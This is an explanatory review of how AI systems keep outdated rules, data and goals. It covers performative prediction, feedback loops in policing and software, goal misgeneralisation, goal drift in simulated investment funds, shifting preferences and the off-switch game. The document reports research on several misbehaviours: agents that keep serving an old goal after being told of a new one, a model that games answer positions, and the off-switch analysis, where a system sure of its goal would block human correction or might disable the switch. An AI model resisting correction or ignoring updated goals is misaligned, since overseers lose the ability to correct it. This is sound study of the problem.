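On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9, the two best results among eight models. The researchers also compared each agent's descriptions of the rule before and after the change. Gemini scored 63.7 out of 100 for identifying what had changed, and GPT-6 Sol scored 47.6. Running more trials did not guarantee a higher score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran about 113 per task, compared with Gemini's 88, but scored 52.9.

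When the rule stayed the same throughout, the average score rose by only 6.2 points, and GPT-6 Sol's score hardly changed. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the difficulty of discovering a hidden rule at all, rather than from unannounced changes to it.

Agents can also write poor rules for themselves. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had agents play unfamiliar text games several times and carry their experience from one attempt to the next. In one game, players combine ingredients to make gems. After a single combination failed, an agent based on Claude Opus 5 added a rule to its own instructions that banned many other combinations, including one that would have worked. The rule was wrong from the start, but an agent that inherits only the rule cannot see that it was based on a single failure.

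Keeping the full record of earlier attempts might prevent this, but the results were mixed. With the model Kimi K3, full records matched or beat every method that turned experience into lessons. With Claude Opus 5, a method that rewrote the agent's instructions after each attempt scored higher on average (51.3, against 48.2 for full records), even though that method had produced the mistaken ban.

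### What search, documentation and tests can repair

Search and documentation help only if the agent consults them at the right moment. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents that had learned to use a service which then changed. With complete documentation available, they completed the final task 46% of the time. Putting the documentation in the standing instructions or the tool description raised this to 54 to 55%, and putting it in the task message raised it to 99%.

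A standing instruction to check the documentation before writing lowered success to 29%. The agents followed it 98% of the time in the earlier task but only 4% in the final one, when they already had a method that had worked. When the documentation lacked the answer, an instruction in the task message to search it made every agent do so, but only 25% succeeded, compared with 23% without the instruction.

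Checking the result worked better than checking the method. The researchers told agents to read back what the service had stored and correct any mismatch before reporting that they had finished. The success rate rose to 91% with complete documentation and 69% with incomplete documentation. The agents still tried the old method first and noticed the error afterwards, so they averaged 6.5 calls to the model per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about 3 when their experience was still valid.

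Running code can expose outdated methods in the same way, because calling a function that no longer exists produces an error. But an error message does not always lead to a repair. Rasyidi and Faiz gave models programs that worked in one version of Qiskit but failed in a newer one, along with the error message and notes on what had changed. Depending on the model, 19 to 59% of the repairs succeeded. An agent that can keep trying might do better.

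Tests are also less useful when an outdated method still runs. A deprecated function may give the right answer for years before its maintainers remove it, and an altered one may give a different answer without raising an error. Tests can go out of date too. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) examines whether coding agents can identify obsolete tests and add missing ones after a program changes. An agent that keeps editing its code until an obsolete test passes could end up restoring the old behaviour.

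*Executable Code Knowledge* (2026) presents a prototype that links each note to the code it describes and automatically marks the note as stale if that code changes. The prototype gave the right result in all 67 of its tests on real projects, but someone still has to decide whether a stale note is wrong. It also works only if the reason for a note is in the code. It could flag the town's import ban when the engineer repaired the program, but not when the county finished its review or the town changed its mind about draining water quickly.

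## How automated decisions make old patterns harder to change

An outdated note in an agent's memory lasts because nobody deletes it. Other outdated rules are harder to remove because of entrenchment, which means that using a rule makes it harder to replace. Using the rule affects the evidence that would show it is out of date, or the habits of the people who work with it.

### How a decision shapes the next model's data

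Suppose a bank charges a higher interest rate to borrowers whose predicted chance of default is above 15%. During a recession, 20% of self-employed builders default at the ordinary rate, so the bank moves builders to the higher one. After the recession, only 10% of them would default at the ordinary rate. But the higher rate makes a loan harder to repay, and 20% of the builders who pay it still default. The loop then runs like this:

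1. The model predicts that 20% of builders will default.
2. The bank charges them the higher rate.
3. 20% of them default, and the bank records the outcomes.
4. The bank retrains the model on these records, and it predicts 20% again.

Retraining the model more often doesn't help. The records are new and the prediction is accurate, but none of the builders who borrow from the bank pay the ordinary interest rate any more, so the records contain no evidence that builders would now default half as often at that rate.

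### Stable models and good models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest loss on a fixed population of cases. With performative predictions, the population depends on the model. Write θ for the numbers inside the model and D(θ) for the cases that result from using it. The performative risk is then:

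PR(θ) = the expected loss of model θ on cases from D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the cases that result from using it, so retraining on those cases produces the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the cases that its own use would produce.

For the bank, predicting a default rate of either 20% or 10% for builders is stable. If it predicted 10%, it would charge the ordinary rate and 10% would default. The average squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the first prediction and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the second, so the lower prediction is better for the bank's accuracy as well as for the builders. The bank has no records from which it could learn this. The 2025 paper *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* similarly calls a predictor stable if the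 data it gives rise to cannot refute its optimality.

A model can be the only stable one and still not be optimal. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model predicts that the chance of a "yes" for one kind of case is ½ + θ, while the actual chance is ½ + μ + εθ. μ is the underlying pattern, and ε is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. If μ and ε are both 0.2, a model that starts with θ at 0.2 moves to 0.24 after one retraining and 0.248 after the next, approaching the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that value, the model predicts a 75% chance of "yes", and 75% of the outcomes are "yes".

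The squared error is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. That model predicts 83% "yes" when only 77% of the outcomes are "yes". It still has the lowest error because its influence makes the outcomes more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. "Optimal" here means the smallest loss for whoever uses the model, which may not be good for the people it affects.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is suitably smooth and curved, and if a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. Under related conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that the two can be far apart, and develop methods that minimise performative risk directly. The condition about small changes often fails in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative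 Prediction* (2026) points out that abrupt changes in the data are common when people act on a threshold. For example, if the bank's prediction rises from 14% to 16%, the interest rate jumps and more builders default.

Some feedback loops make a pattern swing back and forth instead of lasting. Suppose a college tutors students whose predicted chance of dropping out is above 20%, and the tutoring cuts their actual chance from 30% to 10%. A model retrained on data from the tutored students predicts 10% for similar students, so the college stops tutoring and 30% drop out. The next retrained model predicts 30%, and the college starts tutoring again.

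### Two police districts with equal crime

A decision can entrench an old pattern even if it only affects what people observe. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled a police department with one officer and two districts. Each day, the department sends the officer to a district chosen at random, with chances in proportion to the crimes on record there. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds it to that district's record. Mathematicians call this kind of process a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball from an urn holding balls of two colours, puts it back and adds another of the same colour.

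Suppose district A once had three times as much crime as district B, and the police department holds 6 records for A and 2 for B. Crime has since become equal, and the officer now has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district. The officer still goes to A 75% of the time because A has 75% of the records, so A gains three new records on average for every one in B. After the next discovery, A's share of the records will be 7/9 with a probability of 75%, or 6/9 with a probability of 25%. The average is still 75%, so new records don't, on average, move the patrols towards an equal split.

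In the long run, A's share of patrols settles at a random value between 0 and 1, drawn from a beta distribution whose shape here depends only on the starting records. With 6 and 2 records, A has about a 94% chance of ending up with more than half the patrols, and there is only about a 7% chance that the split ends up within five points of equal. A longer history makes the old pattern harder to change. With 600 and 200 records, there is a 95% chance that A's final share will be between about 72% and 78%.

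Even a slight difference in crime between the districts makes the result more extreme. If the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the share of patrols in the second district eventually approaches 100%.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past incidents on record. They used estimates of drug use to set the true rates at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first district should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When the only data came from incidents that officers discovered, the simulation moved towards sending every patrol to the first district, even though each record had a 1% chance of being deleted after every round. Training on recent data, a common remedy for outdated models, fails here because the recent records contain the same bias.

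The proposed correction discards some discoveries before they reach the model. If the officer goes to A 75% of the time, the department drops 75% of the crimes discovered there and 25% of those discovered in B. If crime is equal in both, A then gains records in proportion to 0.75 × 0.25 and B in proportion to 0.25 × 0.75, so their records grow at the same rate. Residents' reports do not depend on where the officer goes, so the department keeps them all. When the researchers applied the correction to the data for PredPol, a commercial policing program, its simulated patrols still fluctuated, but around the right shares.

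Ensign and colleagues assume in their model that patrols do not deter crime, that the department keeps only a count of crimes, and that discoveries and reports both reflect the true crime rate. They acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, and say their correction might fail in that case. Their evidence comes from simulations, so it shows how old records could keep directing patrols but not how often this has happened in real cities. They also assume that patrols should be in proportion to crime, which is a choice about what policing is for.

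### Does AI favour software that is already popular?

Many people's separate choices could create a similar loop. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose one for software in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, whose title refers to the idea that the rich get richer. Popular programming languages provide more training data, so AI models write better code in them. Developers who rely on AI therefore have a reason to choose popular languages, and the code they publish becomes training data for later models.

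The study tested the link between a programming language's popularity and how well AI models write code in it. Five models each tried to solve 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, in nine languages. Each of the resulting 135,495 programs had one chance to pass the site's tests. The table gives the pass rates for three of the models and six of the languages, with popularity ranks from the TIOBE index.

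| Language (rank in June 2025) | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python (1) | 79.8% | 67.9% | 42.0% |
| C (3) | 67.8% | 58.6% | 38.4% |
| Go (7) | 76.8% | 50.2% | 39.2% |
| Rust (13) | 71.2% | 51.8% | 24.1% |
| Erlang (46) | 24.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Racket (not ranked) | 20.8% | 17.1% | 2.0% |

The gap between Python and the two rarest languages is very large. With GPT-4o mini, 2,701 of the 3,011 Erlang programs could not be compiled into working programs. But scores do not fall steadily with popularity. DeepSeek-V3 did better in Go and Rust than in C, although the study counts C as popular and the other two as less popular.

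Gu and colleagues report an average gap of 44.8 points between popular and less popular programming languages for DeepSeek-V3, but the gap calculated from their pass rates is only 28 points. They also claim that a language's popularity predicts success better than a model's ability does. But DeepSeek-V3 passed 71% of the problems in Rust, and GPT-4o mini passed only 42% in Python.

In a second test, coding tools tried to build 17 kinds of application, such as a library management system, using each of six combinations of software frameworks (ready-made structures for building applications). The experimenter gave them no help beyond pasting in error messages. Established combinations usually worked within one to three attempts, while less common ones often needed more than five or never worked.

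Further studies suggest that familiarity matters more than popularity alone. *Declarative by Design, Assistable Only by Convention* (Ahmed and Deshpande, 2026) tested three coding assistants by having them write the same program with ten frameworks for building AI agents. Each framework was scored from 0 to 1 on how closely the results matched a human-written version and whether they ran correctly. Agno, which follows familiar conventions, scored 0.55, while DSPy, which introduces new concepts, scored 0.07. A new product may therefore do well if it resembles older ones, which would entrench a way of designing software more than any particular product.

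None of these experiments measured whether developers changed their choice of software because of AI. Gu and colleagues infer that part of the loop, and say they cannot separate the effect of AI from advantages that popular languages already had.

### What later adoption data show

GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, says the loop is already under way. The main evidence in its *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* is the rise of TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare what type of data each variable holds. TypeScript became the site's most-used language in August 2025. According to InfoQ (2026), it had 2.636 million contributors, 66% more than a year earlier, and popular frameworks had begun to use it by default. Idan Gazit, head of GitHub's research group, offers another explanation for its growth in GitHub's *TypeScript,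 Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development*. He says explicit types give him a quick way to check code that AI has written.

TypeScript's rise on GitHub fits the idea that AI affects developers' choices, but it is weak evidence that the most popular language keeps gaining, because TypeScript was behind both Python and JavaScript before it overtook them. It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* reports that six languages accounted for nearly 80% of new projects. That share is high, but without comparable figures for earlier years, it doesn't show whether AI increased the concentration.

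Other data suggest that coding agents may not be narrowing the range of programming languages developers use. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that developers in some less common languages, such as Dart and Ruby, used coding agents about as much as those in major languages, though it had little data on truly rare languages. In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) followed 5,346 developers on GitHub around the time each first used Claude Code, a coding agent. In the month developers started using it, the average number of languages each used rose by 2.5, from a baseline of 0.9 per month. About two-thirds of the increase remained when the researchers excluded all code written with Claude.

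Quispe and Xu, who both have ties to GitHub, do not claim that the agent caused the increase, because developers may have adopted it when they started a project in a new language. Overall variety can also fall even as each developer uses more languages. For example, if every Haskell programmer adds TypeScript and writes most new code in it, Haskell's share falls.

Naming conventions within a programming language may be converging too. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) found that projects with signs of AI use tend to have longer variable and function names and, in several languages, to make more use of naming patterns that were already common. This is an association, and it concerns style rather than the choice of technology. The difference in AI performance is well established for the older models tested, but its effect on what developers adopt remains uncertain.

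### When people and a model count the same evidence twice

A feedback loop between a chatbot and its users could also entrench a mistaken belief. Suppose someone measures a quantity once and tells a chatbot the result. The developer trains the next version on such conversations, and that version repeats the figure to the same person, who takes it as independent confirmation even though both figures come from one measurement. If the person then reports the result more confidently, the next version may do the same.

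Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. A group of agents, which can be people or AI models, tries to estimate a fixed number. In each round, every agent makes a new measurement with some random error and combines all its own measurements with what other agents currently believe. Each agent has a precision, a measure of confidence that is higher when the agent thinks its estimate has less uncertainty. If p is the precision from an agent's own measurements and q is its combined precision, the whole group's confidence changes as follows:

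q(next round) = p(next round) + W × q(this round)

W is the trust matrix, a table of how much each agent trusts the others. An entry of 0 means ignoring the other agent, 1 means accepting its stated confidence in full, and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. The spectral radius of W is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, which describe how a matrix stretches things when applied repeatedly. In the long run, borrowed confidence grows by roughly this factor each round.

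Under the theorem, every agent's belief converges to the truth if the spectral radius is below 1, but if it is above 1, there is at least one agent whose belief has zero probability of converging to the truth. As printed, the theorem refers to each agent's own average, which would reach the truth anyway, but the reasoning and simulations concern the combined beliefs. When the spectral radius is above 1, the confidence agents take from one another grows exponentially, while they gain new evidence at a steady rate. The earliest measurements, including their errors, therefore keep the most weight.

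The paper's main case has one language model and N − 1 people who talk only to the model. The model trusts each person by a factor λ₁, and each person trusts the model by λ₂. The spectral radius exceeds 1 when:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 101 agents (one model and 100 people), trust factors of 0.1 put the system exactly at the threshold, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Lock-in occurs if both factors are above 0.1. If both are 0.2, each trip from people to the model and back multiplies borrowed confidence by 4, so after ten trips it is about a million times larger.

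How easily this condition is met depends on how trust changes with the size of the group. According to the paper, people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight. If the model took an average of the 100 people, with λ₁ = 0.01 for each, lock-in would require λ₂ to be above 1, meaning that people would have to trust the model's stated confidence more than their own. Agents in the theorem also combine beliefs in a fixed way, so nobody notices the double counting and corrects for it.

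Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to see how this might work with opinions expressed in ordinary language. The same model acted as an authority that summarised the group's views and sent the summary back. In one example, opinions began in two opposing groups and ended close together after 200 rounds. On all four topics tested, the group converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts. The simulation therefore shows that the loop can produce agreement under these conditions, but it doesn't show that real users would behave the same way.

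The researchers also analysed WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages and checked whether its trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a newer version of the model. For ideas related to morality, politics or religion, the trend turned downwards at all three switches in the main analysis. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

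The new versions may have differed in other ways that changed how people used them, and less variety does not mean people believed anything false. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments. Whether AI could lock in moral values as well as factual beliefs is a separate question about goals.

### What can weaken entrenchment

New evidence from outside the loop can weaken an old pattern, but it may take a long time. In the policing model, residents' reports eventually bring two districts with equal crime back to an equal split, even if the reports have little weight. Suppose district A starts with 75% of the records, an excess of 25 points. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the excess halves once the records have grown to roughly 2.8 times their original size. If reports have only a tenth of the weight, the records must grow to about 45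 times their original size, so a department with 800 old records would need about 36,000 before the excess halved. The correction also depends on the reports being accurate, and if crime is unequal, reports reduce the error but don't remove it. For the two Oakland districts, equal weighting gives the first about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%.

Deliberate exploration means making some decisions differently to learn from them. Ensign and colleagues note that sending the officer to a random district each day would reveal that the districts have equal crime. The bank could likewise give 200 randomly chosen builders the ordinary rate. If its model is right about them, about 40 will default, give or take around 6 by chance. If only 20 default, the bank has strong evidence that its high rate is causing half of the defaults. The bank loses some interest during the test, and testing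 looser rules can have worse consequences when a mistake harms other people.

Competition can provide similar evidence without a planned experiment. A rival bank that charges builders the ordinary rate will find that they usually repay, and can win their business. This works only if the rival uses a different model and different data. In software, AI models do not all favour the same products. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared code that six models wrote using 170 Python libraries. Code quality differed greatly in about 11% of the pairs of similar libraries, but the library that produced better code usually varied from model to model. Better prompts also narrowed the gaps. A developer can therefore sometimes change the model or the prompt instead of giving up a less popular library.

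AI may also make it cheaper to replace old systems. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) examines whether organisations can now build software they used to buy. It cites a McKinsey survey, with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. One public project used agents to produce 12 applications in 12 days, but these are early versions and nobody has verified how complete or reliable they are.

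Broader market figures do not yet show a shift away from bought software. Its share of US investment rose, and so did installations of the commercial products that Malo and colleagues tracked. Writing the code is also only part of the cost of replacing a system. An organisation has to check the new system, move its data and staff to it, maintain it and pay for any failures. Malo and colleagues say it is still an open question whether AI also reduces the costs of checking, maintenance and failure.

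Even when a system is easy to replace, the new one can repeat the old pattern if it uses the old data. A police department could rebuild its patrol software in a week, but if the new version uses the same 600 and 200 records and the same method, it will still send about three-quarters of patrols to district A.

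## What happens when people's goals change and the system's do not

Replacing old data and old software does not help if the new system has the wrong goal. Suppose the town's culvert tool still chooses fast-draining pipes after the town has decided to store storm water. There are three possible explanations:

- The engineers gave the tool the goal of draining water quickly. That was correct at the time, but the town has since dropped the goal.
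- The engineers trained the tool to protect houses. In every past case, the pipe that protected the houses also drained the road fastest, so the tool learned to choose fast-draining pipes.
- The tool's written summaries state the new goal correctly, but its designs still serve the old one.

The pipes may look the same in each case, but what the engineers need to do depends on the cause. If the town has dropped the old goal, they have to replace it in the tool. If the tool learned the wrong goal, they need training cases in which protecting houses and draining roads require different pipes. If only the summaries are right, they have to check the designs rather than rely on the summaries.

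### Goals that match only in training

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in later use. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely.

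In their best-known experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The reward had been correct throughout, but moving right had always led to the coin and was apparently easier to learn than getting the coin.

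Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common. But to use this fix, a developer has to know which two goals the training cases fail to separate. In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of runs, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

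*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an example closer to an outdated rule. An agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but they protect it from monsters. The researchers trained the agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, then tested it on games of 200 steps. The agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included some time without monsters, behaved almost the same as one trained on the full 200.

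An agent that competently pursues an outdated goal can do more damage than one that breaks down. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned, by following an expert, to visit coloured spheres in the right order. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent followed the partner competently and lost more and more points, even though its inputs included the score.

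"Goal" here describes how a system behaves. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the system need not contain any representation of a goal. Several goals may fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have been heading for the wall beside the coin, and Langosco and colleagues needed further tests to show that "move right" fitted better.

Later work has looked for remedies that don't require the developer to predict the confusion. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent reached the correct goal after it continued learning, without rewards, in levels where the coin had been moved. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes choosing training levels by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible score. Both remedies were tested in simple games.

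### Language models and the next year's questions

Language models can fail in the same way. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of working out expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknown values, which the model had to ask for. When the expression was 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. It had learned to ask at least one question, which had always been right in the examples. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned to favour that position, and its behaviour also shifted on kinds of questions it had not been trained on.

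Regular retraining adds recent cases each round, but it did not prevent such failures in a model that Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built for *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They put a year from 2024 to 2027 in front of multiple-choice questions, although the year had no bearing on the answers. They then trained a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to imitate a mixture of three policies, or ways of behaving. The first policy, which supplied 80% of the examples, answered questions labelled 2024 and refused later ones. The second (15%) answered questions labelled up to 2025, and the third (5%) answered those labelled up to 2026.

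Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled 2025, and afterwards to questions labelled 2026.

| Stage | Most common policy | Its share | Accuracy on 2027 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | Answers up to 2024 | 78% | 0% |
| After training on 2025 | Answers up to 2025 | 81% | 0% |
| After training on 2026 | Answers up to 2026 | 96% | 0% |

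Each round corrected the model's behaviour for that round's year but not for the next. After the 2025 round, the model still mostly refused 2026 questions, even though one of its policies could answer them. The policies that answered up to 2025 and up to 2026 earned the same reward on 2025 questions, so the reward did not favour the later one. The earlier one also started with three times the share. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of this training, when two policies earn equal reward, the ratio of the larger one's share to the smaller one's keeps growing.

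The researchers built the 2027 result into the experiment, because all three policies refused questions labelled 2027. The result therefore shows that a model can pass each year's training and still fail the next year, but not that ordinary models do. A simpler version of the experiment confirms that the failure did not come from a lack of ability. The researchers gave the same questions two labels, A and B, and trained a model only on those labelled A. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B.

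### When the system states the new goal but serves the old one

A system can also recognise that a goal has changed and still not act on the change. The assistants in the STALE tests often did this with facts, detecting a change when asked directly but not using it in their plans. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, created a simulated investment fund that can test whether systems do the same with goals.

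Arike and colleagues tested four language models by having each manage an investment fund, buying and selling stocks each quarter. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, might tell the model to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size and then to cut the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The model had to check for itself when the fund reached that size. The researchers measured "goal drift through inaction", which means failing to sell the stocks bought for the earlier goal. All four models drifted further from the new goal the longer they had spent on the old one.

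In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, switching the goal from low emissions to profit. For a fully invested fund, their drift score is the share of its money in stocks that serve the wrong goal. Most of the newer models identified the switch and ended with low scores, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not sell enough of the stocks that served the old goal.

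In a harder version, the older model GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 32 quarters under the first goal and 10 under the second before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently moved all the money to the right stocks within another 10 quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested each new budget accordingly, but kept the old holdings.

Even when every new decision serves the new goal, much of a system can still serve the old one. Suppose a fund holds $80 million in stocks bought for the old goal and receives $10 million a quarter. If the manager invests all the new money for the new goal, sells nothing, and prices stay the same, 44% of the fund will still serve the old goal after ten quarters. Anyone who checked only the new purchases would find no mistakes. A town has the same problem if it designs every new culvert to hold water back but never revisits the old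 ones.

Unclear instructions can cause some of these failures. In a related test, GPT-5-mini had trouble when the prompt did not say that the whole budget included stocks already held, but it consistently reached the goal when the prompt made this clear. The main tests used the clearer wording, so ambiguity does not explain all the failures.

Menon and colleagues also replaced the goal without announcing it. After the models had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers edited the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before acting usually switched. The test cannot show whether the models that kept pursuing profit missed the edit or gave more weight to the record of their earlier decisions.

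These were simulations with ten runs per setting, and newer models may do better. *AgentChangeBench* (2025) tested less dramatic changes of mind in 315 customer-service tasks across banking, retail and air travel. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered fastest when the customer's goal changed, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lagged in banking.

### Earlier or later preferences

In the fund experiments, the researchers had decided which goal was right. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines cases where the right goal is hard to determine. In one, a woman called Alice tells her AI assistant, for health reasons, to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant cannot follow both her earlier preference and her later one.

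Reinforcement learning normally uses a single reward function R, which scores each action. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's current state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

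In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he rates this at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates it at +100. Suppose that showing him nothing scores 0. If the system serves whatever preferences Bob has at each moment, showing him the material for n steps gives a total of:

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

The total is positive from the third step onwards, so the best plan under this objective is to convert Bob. A system that served only his initial preferences would not do this. But if he started out as a believer, that system would try to keep him one, and to convert him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

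Serving someone's initial preferences can also change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
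|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to being influenced |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path |
| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
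| The person now, ignoring all later effects | Can favour clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Someone has to justify the choice |
| Every version, each of which must prefer the result to inaction | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

Some existing systems come close to the riskier objectives. Recommendation systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks serve the person at each moment. Developers train many chatbots on ratings that people give after reading the answer. This training resembles serving the person at the end and can reward flattery.

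More data about Bob would not settle whose judgement should count, since the example already assumes that the system knows all his preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence can seem desirable if the story changes and the numbers stay the same. If the conspiracy theories were piano lessons, many people would side with the later Bob. The examples are deliberately simple, and they show that each objective can fail but don't measure how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also note that people often help friends whose preferences change, without any general theory of how to do it.

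A town has an advantage over Alice because it has a procedure for changing its decisions. If the council votes to store storm water, the new decision normally replaces the old one. The problem returns if the software influences the vote, for instance by reporting the cost of every storage basin but not the flood damage it would prevent.

### Why an uncertain system should let people stop it

If a system may be wrong about what people want, one answer is to let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a system that tries to serve a person has a reason to allow this. The system does not know exactly how much an action is worth to the person, and it can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

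Suppose the action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.9 and −20 with a probability of 0.1, and that the person knows which is true. The system's options have these average values:

- acting at once: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7
- switching itself off: 0
- letting the person decide: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Deferring is worth 2 more than acting because the person stops the action in the one case in ten where it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the system assigns some probability to both a good and a bad result.

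If the system is certain that the action is worth +10, acting and deferring both have a value of 10, so it gains nothing by deferring. If it also expects the person to make occasional mistakes, it calculates a higher value for preventing the person from intervening. An outdated goal is therefore dangerous in a system that is certain of the goal, because the system would treat a correction as the person's mistake.

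The original game does not include time, but the same arithmetic suggests how doubt should grow. Suppose the action was certainly worth +10 when people last confirmed the goal, and that each year since then there has been a 1% chance that their goals changed permanently, making the action worth −20. After ten years, the chance that the action is harmful is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, close to the 10% in the example. A system that still assigned a 100% probability to the goal being correct would calculate no benefit from checking with people.

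The argument weakens if the person can err. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth:

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−20) = 9 − 11e

Deferring to a person is better than acting only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the child switch it off. The case for deferring therefore depends on how reliably people oversee systems.

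The system may also misjudge how uncertain it should be. Suppose the true chance of harm is 10%, but the system puts it at 1%, and the person errs 5% of the time. The system estimates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4, so it acts. In fact, acting is worth 7 and deferring 8.45. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a system with too much doubt will be ineffective. In the original example, asking for approval is not worthwhile, even with a perfect supervisor, if each request lowers the payoff by more than 2.

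Later papers have relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human error, and calls the original assumptions about these typically unrealistic. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, again found that a system will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences. But uncertainty may not be enough. In the original game, the system can learn what the person wants only from their decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if there were other sources of information, a system might have reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

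### Value lock-in and ProgressGym

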